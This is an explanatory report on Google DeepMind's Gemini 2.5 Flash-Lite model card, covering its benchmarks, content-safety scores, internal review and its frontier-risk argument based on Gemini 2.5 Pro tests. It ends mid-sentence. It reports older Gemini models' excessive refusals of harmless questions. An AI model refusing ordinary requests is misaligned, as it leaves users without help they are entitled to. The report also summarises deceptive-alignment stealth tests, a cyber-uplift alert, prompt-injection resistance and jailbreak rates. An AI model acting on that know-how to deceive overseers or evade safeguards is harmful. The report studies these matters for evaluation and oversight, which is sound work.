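# Google DeepMind's Model Card for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (June 2025)

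## What is the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model card?

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a large language model that Google released in 2025 as the cheapest and fastest member of its Gemini 2.5 family. The family also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mid-priced model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three. The Flash-Lite model card is a short public document in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes the model, its test results, its limits and its safety measures.

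*We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) announced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 17 June 2025 as a preview, Google's label for an early public release. The model became generally available, Google's label for a stable release meant for production use, on 22 July. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025), published that day, gave the price as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.30 and $2.50, according to TechTarget's *Google advances Gemini with low-cost Flash-Lite 2.5*. At those rates, sorting a million customer messages of 500 tokens each, with a ten-token answer to each, would cost about $54 with Flash-Lite and $175 with Flash.

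Google built the model to handle large volumes of simple requests that need quick answers, such as translation and classification. Kilpatrick and Gleicher describe one early customer that translates videos into more than 180 languages and another that turns recordings of product demonstrations into written documentation.

Developers can run Flash-Lite in two modes. In non-thinking mode, the model answers immediately. In thinking mode, it reasons first, which takes longer but tends to help on harder problems. Developers can also set a "thinking budget", which limits how much the model reasons. The card has a separate column for each mode because the two can score quite differently on the same test.

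Google has started to phase out the model but has not fully retired it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite*, the product page for business customers, gives 20 October 2026 as the retirement date. A footnote says the date applies only to Google Cloud's platform and that models may remain available through the Gemini API, Google's separate interface for software developers. The page still listed the model as generally available in early December, so it is unclear whether Google Cloud withdrew it on schedule. On 18 September 2026, Google limited API access to the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, and directed new projects to 3.5 Flash-Lite or 3.8 Flash. On 1 December, it began rerouting API requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models. 2.5 Flash-Lite stayed available and "not deprecated", according to the copy of Google's notice in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release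 Notes*.

### Purpose and versions

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) opens by explaining that a model card provides essential information about a model, including its known limitations, Google's measures against them, and its safety performance. Google may revise a card as it improves the model or its tests. For more detail, Google directs readers to the Gemini 2.5 technical report, which covers the whole family and is longer and closer to an academic paper. Some of the card is standard text, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), dated 26 June, opens with the same two paragraphs.

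At least three versions of the Flash-Lite card have existed. All the figures below come from the copy dated 22 July 2025, the day the model became generally available. In a footnote to that copy's safety table, Google DeepMind says it has reordered the rows since "previous iterations" of the card, so there was at least one earlier version, presumably from the June preview. Google DeepMind adds that the types of evaluation stayed the same, but doesn't say whether the scores did.

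The model probably did not change between June and July. Kilpatrick and Gleicher told developers that the stable release was the "same underlying model" as the preview, and the July card labels its benchmark results "as of June 2025". If any scores changed between the two versions, the more likely cause is a change in how Google measured them.

The third version is from 26 September 2025, the update date given in the single Flash-Lite entry in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents. One day earlier, Google had released a new preview of the model, which it described in *Continuing to bring you our latest models* as better at following complex instructions, less wordy, and stronger at translation and at handling images and audio. The card for 2.5 Flash, which also got a new preview on 25 September, has the same update date, so it seems likely that Google revised both cards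 to cover the new previews. Google shut down the September preview of Flash-Lite on 31 March 2026, and its changelog shows no second stable release of the model, so the July copy of the card is the one that belongs to the stable model.

Web searches don't turn up the June or September text. The only known difference between the three versions is the reordered rows.

### What the card discloses and omits

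The first of the card's six parts, "Model Information", covers the basics. Flash-Lite accepts text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens at a time, and produces up to 64,000 tokens of text. Its architecture is a sparse mixture of experts, in which a routing mechanism sends each token to only a few of the model's specialised sub-networks ("experts"). The model can therefore be large overall while each token takes little computation to process. Google DeepMind does not give the number of parameters (the values set during training, whose count is the usual measure of a model's size), the number of experts, or the share of them that handles each token. The description also applies to the whole 2.5 family, so it does not explain how Flash-Lite differs in design from Flash or Pro. This is a notable gap because Flash-Lite's selling point is that it is smaller and cheaper.

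The "Model Data" section is similarly general. The data for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw material, "included" publicly available web documents, code, images, audio and video, so some may also have come from other sources. For post-training, the later phase that shapes how a model responds to people, Google used example instructions with answers, records of which answers people preferred, and examples of tool use. It removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. The card does not identify any dataset or give figures for the amount of data, the mix of languages, or how much the filters removed.

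The third part is titled "Implementation and Sustainability". Google trained the model on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units, using its own software. Most of the text is about the advantages of these chips in general. Despite the title, this part includes no figures for energy use, emissions, the number of chips or training time.

The "Intended Usage and Limitations" section follows "Evaluation", which holds the benchmark results. Most of the limitations it lists would apply to almost any language model of the period. The model may make things up and may struggle with cause and effect, complex logic and counterfactual reasoning. The more useful limitations for a developer are that the model may not keep consistently to its thinking budget and that its knowledge ends in January 2025.

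The last and longest part, "Ethics and Safety", contains Google's content policies, a table of safety scores, a summary of the internal review, and a statement on severe risks based on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ends with a list of safety measures described only by short labels, such as "dataset filtering" and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback", with no explanation of how Google applied them or how well each works.

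### Benchmark results

Google DeepMind reports results on twelve benchmarks. It ran the Gemini models itself, through the public developer interface with default settings, and averaged several runs on the smaller tests. Unless marked otherwise, each score is based on one attempt per question. The results selected below give a fair idea of the model's performance.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash-Lite, non-thinking | 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking |
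|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 29.7% | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| GPQA diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 65.2% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, single attempt | Fixing real software bugs | 21.4% | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| FACTS Grounding | Keeping to the facts in a supplied document | 84.6% | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts from memory | 29.9% | 10.7% | 13.0% |

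The text above the results table says that 2.5 Flash-Lite performs significantly better "all-round" than its direct predecessor, 2.0 Flash-Lite, but the table has no scores for 2.0 Flash-Lite. It compares the new model with 2.0 Flash, the next model up in the older generation. The claim may well be true, and 2.0 Flash is if anything the stronger model, but the card does not contain the evidence for it. Readers can't take the missing scores from the older model's own card, because Google DeepMind warns that it has since changed its evaluations and that results are not directly comparable between cards.

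In non-thinking mode, Flash-Lite scores higher than 2.0 Flash on six of the table's fourteen rows, lower on seven, and the same on one. The gains are in mathematics, coding and one test of visual reasoning. In thinking mode, it scores higher than 2.0 Flash on every row except SimpleQA, though several of the margins are small. On single attempts at fixing software bugs, however, Flash-Lite scores four percentage points lower with thinking than without it.

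The largest drop in the table is on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. In non-thinking mode, Flash-Lite got barely a third as many right as 2.0 Flash. Extra reasoning recovered only 2.3 points, which makes sense because a model cannot reason its way to a fact it never stored. The drop is probably because Flash-Lite is a smaller model with less room for facts, but nobody outside Google can check this without published sizes. It matters less for the model's intended uses, where the text to translate or classify comes with the request, and the FACTS Grounding scores suggest that Flash-Lite handles supplied text about as well as 2.0 Flash did. Developers can also connect the model to Google Search. The drop matters more to someone who asks the model questions without supplied text or search, and the only warning in the card's list of limitations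 is the general one about hallucinations.

In the safety table, Google DeepMind uses a different baseline, 2.0 Flash-Lite, and gives only the change from that model to the new one. A reader therefore cannot compare the gains in capability with the changes in safety.

### Google's internal review

Google DeepMind describes several kinds of testing before release. The model's developers ran automated and human evaluations during and after training to track its progress. Specialist teams also did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Automated red teaming used software to do this on a larger scale.

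Staff outside the team that built the model run the assurance evaluations. They withhold their prompts from that team and share only high-level findings, which helps prevent developers from tuning the model to pass the tests without making it safer in general. Google DeepMind calls these evaluations "independent", but the evaluators are independent of the model team, not of the company. The card gives no scores from the evaluations. Its one sentence on the outcome states that the model did as well as 2.0 Flash-Lite or better on content safety, including child safety.

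The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind, made the final decision on release. It gave feedback on early ethics and safety assessments during development and later reviewed the assurance results. The card does not cover who sits on the council, what standard a model has to meet, or whether the council attached any conditions to the release. Every check the card describes took place inside Google, but Google DeepMind notes that its list of evaluations is incomplete, so outsiders may also have tested the model.

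## What do its safety results show?

The safety scores in the card come from automated tests that Google ran during development. They do not include the results of human review or red teaming. Three of the five tests measure how often the model's answers break Google's content policies. Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that it tries to keep its models from producing:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
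- hate speech, such as dehumanising members of a protected group
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or explaining how to do something that could cause real-world harm
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

The card has no separate score for each policy, so readers can't tell whether a change comes from, say, explicit fiction or bad medical advice.

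### Changes from 2.0 Flash-Lite

The table gives the change from 2.0 Flash-Lite, in percentage points, for each mode of the new model.

| Test | What it measures | Better direction | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | Policy violations in answers to text | Down | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| Multilingual safety | Policy violations across several languages | Down | +1.7 | +1.1 |
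| Image to text safety | Policy violations in answers to images | Down | -0.4 | -5.6 |
| Tone | How objective the model sounds when it refuses | Up | +6.2 | +9.9 |
| Instruction following | Following instructions while remaining safe | Up | +29.7 | +32.0 |

A plus sign is bad in the first three rows, which measure policy violations, and good in the last two, which measure tone and instruction following. Both with and without thinking, Flash-Lite broke the policies more often than its predecessor on the text and multilingual tests. Google DeepMind labels all four of these increases "non egregious", a term the card does not define. On images, Flash-Lite did about as well as its predecessor without thinking and clearly better with it. Tone improved, and the gain in instruction following was much larger than any other change.

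Thinking roughly tripled the increase in text violations, but it also produced the table's only large fall, which was in violations on images. The card explains neither effect. One possible explanation for the text result is that the grading software also saw the model's reasoning. In the family's technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the two larger models generally broke the policies a little more often when their reasoning was visible. But that finding comes from different tests of different models, and it would not explain why thinking helped with images.

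### The missing base rates

The card reports changes in percentage points without giving the starting rates, which makes the changes hard to interpret. If 2.0 Flash-Lite violated the policies on 2% of the text prompts, a rise of 3.7 points would take the rate to 5.7%, nearly three times as high. If the old rate was 30%, the same rise would take it to 33.7%, an increase of about an eighth.

The scores set some limits on the underlying rates, because a rate can't fall below zero or exceed 100%. With thinking, the new model's image violation rate was 5.6 points lower than 2.0 Flash-Lite's, so the older model's rate was at least 5.6%. Without thinking, the new model's rate was only 0.4 points lower than the older model's, so it was at least 5.2%. The new model's text violation rate with thinking was at least 3.7%. On instruction following, 2.0 Flash-Lite scored at most 68%, because the new model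 gained 32 points.

The card for a newer model implies a much higher minimum for images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports an image-to-text violation rate 21.7 points lower than 2.5 Flash-Lite's, so 2.5 Flash-Lite must have broken the policies at least 21.7% of the time on that card's version of the test. Google revises its tests between cards, so this minimum does not carry over to the 2025 test. The prompts are also probably chosen to provoke violations, in which case the rate in everyday use would be far lower. Still, 2.5 Flash-Lite may have had a substantial violation rate on this kind of image test, even though images were its best safety result.

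The card also omits the number of prompts, which readers would need to judge whether the smaller changes are real. If each model had answered a separate set of 1,000 prompts and both had a true violation rate of 5%, chance alone would often make their measured rates differ by about a point. On a test of that size, the increases of 1.2 and 1.7 points could be noise, but the increase of 3.7 points probably would not be.

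Google has published actual rates for other models. The technical report gives results from automated red teaming, in which Gemini models try to draw out bad answers. In these tests, 2.0 Flash broke the dangerous-content policy 25.2% of the time and 2.5 Flash 26.9% of the time, so the rate was high for both models and barely rose. The results don't include either generation of Flash-Lite.

### Looking for a baseline in the technical report

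The technical report has safety scores for 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for 2.5 Flash-Lite. In one table, Google compares 2.0 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. A reader might hope to use that table with the card to compare 2.5 Flash-Lite with 1.5 Flash.

This method can be tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, because that model's own card compares it directly with 2.0 Flash. If the method works, subtracting the technical report's 2.0 Flash column from its 2.5 Flash column should give the figures in that card. For text violations, the difference is -8.2 minus -12.7, or +4.5 points. The table below compares the result for every row with the figures in the 2.5 Flash card of 26 June 2025.

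| Test | 2.0 Flash vs. 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Flash vs. 1.5 Flash | Implied change, 2.0 to 2.5 Flash | Change in the 2.5 Flash card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text violations | -12.7 | -8.2 | +4.5 | +8.7 |
| Multilingual violations | -7.8 | +1.1 | +8.9 | +1.55 |
| Image violations | +5.2 | +6.4 | +1.2 | +12.9 |
| Tone | +1.5 | +7.9 | +6.4 | +12.7 |
| Instruction following | -13.2 | +13.6 | +26.8 | +33.5 |

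The model card and the technical report show changes in the same direction in every row, but of different sizes. The gap is smallest for text, at about four points. For images, the technical report implies almost no change, while the card shows a large increase in violations.

Part of the reason is probably that Google keeps changing its tests. Google says in a note to the table that it recently updated the text and multilingual tests and that the results are not comparable with those in earlier reports or cards. The note does not cover the image test, where the gap is widest. The two documents may also have used different versions of 2.5 Flash or different thinking settings. The card's scores for an April preview of 2.5 Flash, which show image violations up 9.6 points, don't match either.

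By the same method, Flash-Lite's text violation rate would be 13.1 points below 1.5 Flash's when Flash-Lite runs without thinking and 10.6 points below when it runs with thinking. Both gaps exceed the method's four-point error for 2.5 Flash, so Flash-Lite probably broke the policies less often than 1.5 Flash on text. The exact figures are not reliable, and for images the method can't show which model broke the policies more often. It also can't provide the missing violation rates themselves, because the technical report gives no rate for 1.5 Flash on these tests.

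### Google's explanation for the increases

Google DeepMind links the increases to a deliberate change in training, meant to make the 2.5 models follow instructions better. These models are more willing to answer prompts that older models may have refused by mistake. Staff reviewed the answers that the software had flagged and found that the regressions were "overwhelmingly" either false positives, meaning acceptable answers wrongly flagged, or "not egregious". The latter mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

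The explanation is plausible, because a model that refuses a prompt has little chance to break a content policy. Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 borderline prompts, a new one answers 90, and one in 20 of each model's answers breaks a policy. Violations would rise from 3 to 4.5 per hundred prompts, even though the new model's answers are no worse on average. More answers also give the software more chances to flag something by mistake.

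Flash-Lite's scores only partly fit this account. Thinking mode has the larger gain in instruction following and the larger increase in text violations, as expected if fewer refusals were the cause. But it also has the smaller increase in multilingual violations and a clear fall in image violations, so something other than the refusal rate must have affected those results.

The explanation also seems to be standard text, so it is weak evidence that Google DeepMind reviewed Flash-Lite's answers carefully, though it may well have done so. Google DeepMind had used the same wording a month earlier in the 2.5 Flash card, for a model with much larger increases. In the 3.1 Flash-Lite card, it again reports that a manual review found the "losses" to be mostly false positives or not egregious, although every row of that card's safety table shows an improvement.

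To check the explanation, a reader would need to know how many answers the software flagged, how many of those the reviewers judged to be false positives, which policies the rest broke, and what Google counts as egregious. The same figures for 2.0 Flash-Lite matter just as much, because the software presumably made mistakes with that model too, and false positives can explain an increase only if they became more common.

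### Refusals and instruction following

There is good evidence that the older models refused too much. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists excessive refusals among that model's main safety limitations and gives "Do I sound Italian?" as an example of a harmless question it might not answer. In the technical report, Google says the 2.0 models were much safer than the 1.5 models but refused many kinds of harmless requests.

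2.0 Flash-Lite had the largest drop in instruction following of the models compared in the technical report. It scored 19.7 points below 1.5 Flash, while 2.0 Flash scored 13.2 points below. 2.5 Flash-Lite's gain of about 30 points is therefore measured against a low score. Adding the two changes together suggests that 2.5 Flash-Lite is only 10 to 12 points above 1.5 Flash, which would mean that more than half of the gain recovered what the previous generation had lost. This is a rough estimate, since the same method was off by almost seven points for 2.5 Flash.

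The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the test. In Google's automated red teaming, unhelpful answers fell from 8.1% for 2.0 Flash to 6.6% for 2.5 Flash, while the 2.5 Flash card reports a 33.5-point gain in instruction following between the same two models. Both results can be right, because the red-teaming attackers were looking for failures, but a 30-point gain on one test does not mean users will see 30% more requests fulfilled.

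Even so, the improvement is valuable for Flash-Lite's intended work. A company that uses it to sort abusive messages or translate crime novels needs a model that will process unpleasant text, and might reasonably accept a small increase in mild violations in exchange for far fewer refusals. A company that runs a chatbot for children might not accept that trade. The card does not give the rates either company would need to decide.

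### The assurance result and the stated limitations

Google's assurance evaluations, run by staff outside the model team, gave a more favourable result. Google DeepMind reports "similar or improved" content safety compared with 2.0 Flash-Lite but doesn't say which areas improved.

This does not necessarily contradict the automated tests, because the prompts were different and "similar" could include a rise of one or two points. But in the 2.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind also describes the assurance results as "similar" to the previous model's, although the automated tests had found increases of 8.7 points in text violations and 12.9 points in image violations. Either the two kinds of test gave very different results or "similar" covers a wide range. The assurance result offers some reassurance that nothing went badly wrong, but without figures it can't show that the increase in text violations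 was harmless.

The card's "Known Safety Limitations" paragraph leaves out both areas where the model got worse. Google DeepMind says there that the main safety limitations relate to tone, an area where the model improved, and that it can sometimes come across as "preachy", though less so than earlier Flash-Lite models. The increases appear in red in the table, but a developer who read only the summary of limitations would not learn that the model breaks the content policies more often on text than the one it replaces.

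### Independent tests

External safety tests that include Flash-Lite by name are hard to find. One is the Alignment Index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a page on the University of Toronto's website. The index ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ninth of 17 models, with a score of 71 out of 100 and a grade of B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.

Flash-Lite's overall score matches the average of three sub-scores. The model scored 55 for respecting human rights in adversarial scenarios on subjects such as privacy and free expression. It scored 93 for resisting political harms such as propaganda and disinformation, and 65 for defending democratic values against authoritarian ones. EuroSafeAI describes the data as preliminary in its certificate for another model on the index. The index has little overlap with Google's six content policies, so it can't confirm or refute the increase in text violations.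 It does suggest that Flash-Lite is not much less safe than 2.5 Flash, at least on political questions.

An outside test of 2.5 Flash is closer to what Google measured. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models, used 20 harmful prompts in each of six categories. On average, 2.5 Flash scored 18.3% for harmful compliance without thinking and 32.5% with it, the same pattern as in Flash-Lite's text scores. On jailbreaks, prompts that use tricks to get around a model's safeguards, thinking instead lowered the success rate from 75.0% to 33.3%. These figures are imprecise because each category had so few prompts, and Flash-Lite may not behave like 2.5 Flash. But they suggest that the effect of thinking on safety depends on the kind of prompt, which a single text score for each mode doesn't capture.

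## Does testing Gemini 2.5 Pro settle the question for Flash-Lite?

For the most severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, Google DeepMind reports no tests of Flash-Lite itself and relies on tests of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. Those tests are good evidence that Flash-Lite lacks the most dangerous abilities, though the evidence is weaker for cyberattacks. They are little help in judging how easily someone could misuse the abilities Flash-Lite does have.

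### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), or FSF, is the company's policy for testing whether its models could enable severe harm and for responding if they could. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, was current when Flash-Lite came out. Google DeepMind revised it in September 2025 and again in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 2.0 covers four risk areas:

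- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks that a model helps someone to prepare or carry out
- cyberattacks that a model assists
- machine learning research, where a model could speed up AI progress to a destabilising rate
- deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control

The FSF sets seven critical capability levels (CCLs) across these areas. A CCL is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. For example, a model reaches the CBRN level if it can help a poorly resourced person or group with scientific procedures enough to make them substantially more able to cause mass casualties. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards and write a case that they are adequate, which a governance body must accept before general release.

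The FSF also uses alert thresholds, which are test scores set below a CCL to warn that a model may soon reach it. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, so if a model stays under the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests should not reach the CCL. Google also tests after exceptional jumps in capability, when that assumption is least safe. If a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which can include pausing deployment.

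Google DeepMind's only statement about which models to test is that it intends to evaluate its "most powerful frontier models" regularly, and any of these that might show an exceptional increase in capability. The FSF does not set an interval between tests or mention smaller models in the same family. Leaving Flash-Lite untested was therefore consistent with the FSF.

### The argument in the card

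The card's argument has two stated premises and one that it leaves implicit:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did not reach any CCL.
2. Flash-Lite is less capable than Pro Preview.
3. A less capable model is unlikely to reach a level that a more capable one did not (implicit).

Google DeepMind concludes that Flash-Lite is "unlikely to reach critical capability levels" and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in place of separate tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* later made the same argument based on Gemini 3 Pro's results.

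"Unlikely" is the right strength for this conclusion because the third premise is only a rule of thumb. A model weaker overall can still be better at a particular task. In the technical report, for example, 2.5 Flash beat 2.5 Pro on one test of very long inputs, 21.0% to 16.4%.

### What the tests of Pro found

The Pro card, updated on 9 May 2025, covers an experimental version of the model from 25 March (03-25) and the preview from 6 May (05-06). The technical report has later results for some of the same tests.

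| Area and test | Pro card, May 2025 | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, expert review of answers | Detailed technical knowledge, but no consistent help through the key bottleneck stages | Same finding |
| Cyber, autonomous attack challenges | 03-25: 75 of 76 easy, 10 of 13 medium, 1 of 13 hard | 74 of 76 easy, 11 of 13 medium, 1 of 13 hard |
| Cyber, key skills | 03-25: 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard; 05-06: 5, 13 and 4 | 7 of 8 easy, 14 of 28 medium, 6 of 12 hard |
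| Machine learning research tasks | Average score of 0.73, where 1 equals a good human-written solution | Best solutions scored 50% to 125% of the best expert-written ones |
| Deceptive alignment | 2 of 5 stealth challenges, 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges | Same result |

Google found that Pro reached none of the seven CCLs, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. On deceptive alignment, Pro mostly failed the situational awareness challenges, which test whether a model can work out and use the details of its own deployment. Google's own open-ended CBRN tests did not cover chemistry, which the company left to outside testers.

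The evidence is weakest for one of the two machine learning levels, the ability to substantially speed up AI progress, for instance to twice its 2020–2024 rate. Google had no dedicated test for this level and answered "likely no" because Pro did poorly on research tasks compared with experts. By the time of the technical report, Pro's best solutions had beaten the best expert ones on two tasks. Pro was still below the alert threshold, which Google had set above human performance because the tasks are short and need little context.

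### The cyber alert that the card leaves out

Pro crossed one alert threshold, for Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this CCL if its help cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less of what they would cost with 2024 AI tools. In the May card, Google said revisions "in the next few months" might produce a model that reached the level. Google was preparing a response plan, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

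Google released the Flash-Lite preview less than six weeks later. The July card for Flash-Lite reports that Pro reached no CCL but mentions neither the alert nor the response plan. Readers have to open Pro's own card to learn that Pro came close enough to a CCL to trigger the alert.

The tests of the May preview were also partial. Google repeated a subset of the cyber tests on the 05-06 version and found that it performed about as well as the March version and did not reach the CCL. Google ran no new tests in the other three areas because the March version had stayed below the alert thresholds. The Flash-Lite card relies on the Pro Preview results, so in those three areas it ultimately relies on tests of the March version.

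Google partly fills this gap in the technical report, where it says that versions of Pro up to June also reached no CCL. But Pro's result on the hard key-skills challenges, which are set at the level of an experienced security professional, rose from four out of 12 to six. Some of that rise may come from extra attempts, because Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It gave Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, but doesn't give the number for the earlier result in the May card.

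The alert makes the case for Flash-Lite weaker on Cyber Uplift Level 1 than on the other six CCLs. Pro stayed below the alert threshold on those six, so Google's safety buffer should cover any model developed before the next tests, even one slightly more capable than Pro. The buffer no longer does this for Cyber Uplift Level 1, so the conclusion there depends on how much weaker Flash-Lite is than Pro.

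### How much weaker is Flash-Lite?

The gap between Pro and Flash-Lite on general benchmarks is large. The table compares the 05-06 version of Pro Preview with Flash-Lite in thinking mode, which is usually Flash-Lite's stronger mode.

| Benchmark | Pro Preview 05-06 | Flash-Lite, thinking | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.0% | 66.7% | 16.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.0% | 63.1% | 19.9 |
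| SWE-Bench Verified, multiple attempts (fixing software bugs) | 63.2% | 44.9% | 18.3 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 76.5% | 27.1% | 49.4 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 50.8% | 13.0% | 37.8 |
| Global MMLU Lite (knowledge across languages) | 88.6% | 84.5% | 4.1 |

The scores come from different cards, so the exact gaps may be inaccurate. But Pro scores higher on every benchmark the two cards share, mostly by margins too wide for a difference in method to explain, so the second premise is almost certainly true of general ability.

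None of these benchmarks measures a severe risk directly. The coding tests are probably the closest to cyber skills, and Flash-Lite is well behind on both. It also recalls facts poorly, which should make it less useful for CBRN attacks, because Google considers the kind of scientific knowledge that Google tests for necessary, but not sufficient, for causing severe harm. A search tool could partly make up for Flash-Lite's poor recall.

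Google could have checked the cyber premise directly by running the key-skills benchmark on Flash-Lite. The benchmark has only 48 challenges, and Google had already used it for a quick retest of Pro in May. A low score would have supported the argument on the CCL where support was most needed.

Flash-Lite's low price complicates the comparison because users can afford more attempts with it. Suppose a strong model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts and a weak one in 3%. The chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts with the strong model and 84% in 60 attempts with the weak one. If both sets of attempts cost the same, the weak model is the better buy. This only works if the weak model can sometimes do the task and the user can tell when it has succeeded. On the hardest cyber challenges, the weak model's chance of success may be close to zero, and then extra attempts would help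 very little. Flash-Lite's low price alone probably doesn't bring it up to a CCL, but benchmark scores don't account for price.

### Misuse below the critical levels

A CCL describes what a model can do without safeguards, so the quality of Flash-Lite's safeguards doesn't affect whether it reaches one. Safeguards do matter for lesser harms, because a weak model that complies with a malicious request can be more useful to a criminal than a strong one that refuses.

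Flash-Lite's content-safety scores measure changes from 2.0 Flash-Lite, while Pro's measure changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a reader can't use them to tell which of the two new models breaks Google's policies more often.

The technical report gives some evidence that resistance to misuse does not consistently rise or fall with model size. Google tested several models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. Among the 2.5 models, Flash resisted better than the larger Pro in two of three kinds of test, and Pro did better in the third. Among the 2.0 models, Flash-Lite resisted better than Flash in two of the three. Google attributes this to Flash-Lite's lower capability, not to stronger defences.

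Google credits much of the 2.5 models' improvement to training against these attacks. The results do not include 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its model card does not list this training among its safety measures, but Google DeepMind says the list is incomplete. Flash-Lite could be more or less resistant than Pro.

Outside testing doesn't settle the question either. Google says in the technical report that its external testing programme concentrates on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and that it had not yet carried out external safety testing on the Flash models. The outside groups tested the 05-06 version of Pro and found, for example, that its answers on chemical and biological attacks were often accurate but too general to enable a malicious actor.

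One group of tests covered democratic harms and radicalisation, including how far Pro complied with harmful requests. Google had no matching internal tests. The results from this group carry over least well to Flash-Lite, because compliance depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on how capable it is.

### A comparison with the EU's conditions

The European Union has since published conditions for this kind of argument in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool that helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) gives the publication date as 10 July 2025 and lists Google among the signatories. The code came out after the Flash-Lite preview and only 12 days before the July card, so it is useful as a standard for judging the argument, but it did not govern the release.

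The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a given systemic risk, such as CBRN or cyberattacks. The model is then exempt from independent external evaluation for that risk. The developer must make a separate comparison for each risk, and each comparison must be between single versions of the models. The Flash-Lite card makes one comparison for all risks, and its reference model's results come from two versions.

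Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably qualify as a reference model. It was on the market before the code came out, and the code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models. The remaining requirement is that there are no other reasonable grounds to think Pro's risks are unacceptable. The cyber alert is a reason for some caution here, but Google found that Pro was below the CCL.

Flash-Lite would then have to meet three conditions. The first is that the developer has looked for risks and does not reasonably foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. Google DeepMind may have made this assessment internally, but the card does not discuss it. The code lists scalability as a possible source of risk, and its examples, rapid operation and processing large volumes, are Flash-Lite's main selling points.

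The second condition is that the new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Flash-Lite easily meets this on general ability. But the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, also requires the benchmarks to measure capabilities specific to the risk. The Commission's document requires only "relevant" benchmarks. The card has no risk-specific scores for Flash-Lite, so it would not meet the web version's wording. Under either wording, mathematics and science scores are weak evidence about cyberattacks.

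The third condition is that the models have no known differences that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. In both versions of the text, these include differences in propensities (how a model tends to behave) and in safety mitigations. The card's published case is weakest here because it relies only on capability. Google DeepMind could probably have strengthened it by reporting content-safety and prompt-injection results for Flash-Lite and Pro on the same tests.

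The European Commission also requires a safety margin for uncertainty and a fallback in case the reference model loses its status. If that happens, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. The Flash-Lite card has no such provision. If better testing later showed that Pro had reached the cyber level, the card's argument would no longer rule out that level for Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind does not say whether it would then test Flash-Lite.

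## What did outside observers say, and what did Google's later cards do?

A general web search found no outside comment on the Flash-Lite card itself, though it could have missed a remark in a long newsletter or forum thread. Outsiders paid more attention to the larger models. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies on safety, covers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Flash-Lite. It rates Google's level of detail on biological and chemical risks as "moderate" and Anthropic's as "high".

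In *Breaking changes migrating from 2.0-flash-lite to 2.5-flash-lite*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that 2.5 Flash-Lite seemed unusable for classifying and moderating uploaded images, which the developer had been doing with 2.0 Flash-Lite. The complaint is about the model rather than the card, which has no score for that kind of work.

### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

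The main dispute over Google's 2.5 documentation began in late March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article in Fortune, reported that critics saw this as a breach of the company's public commitments:

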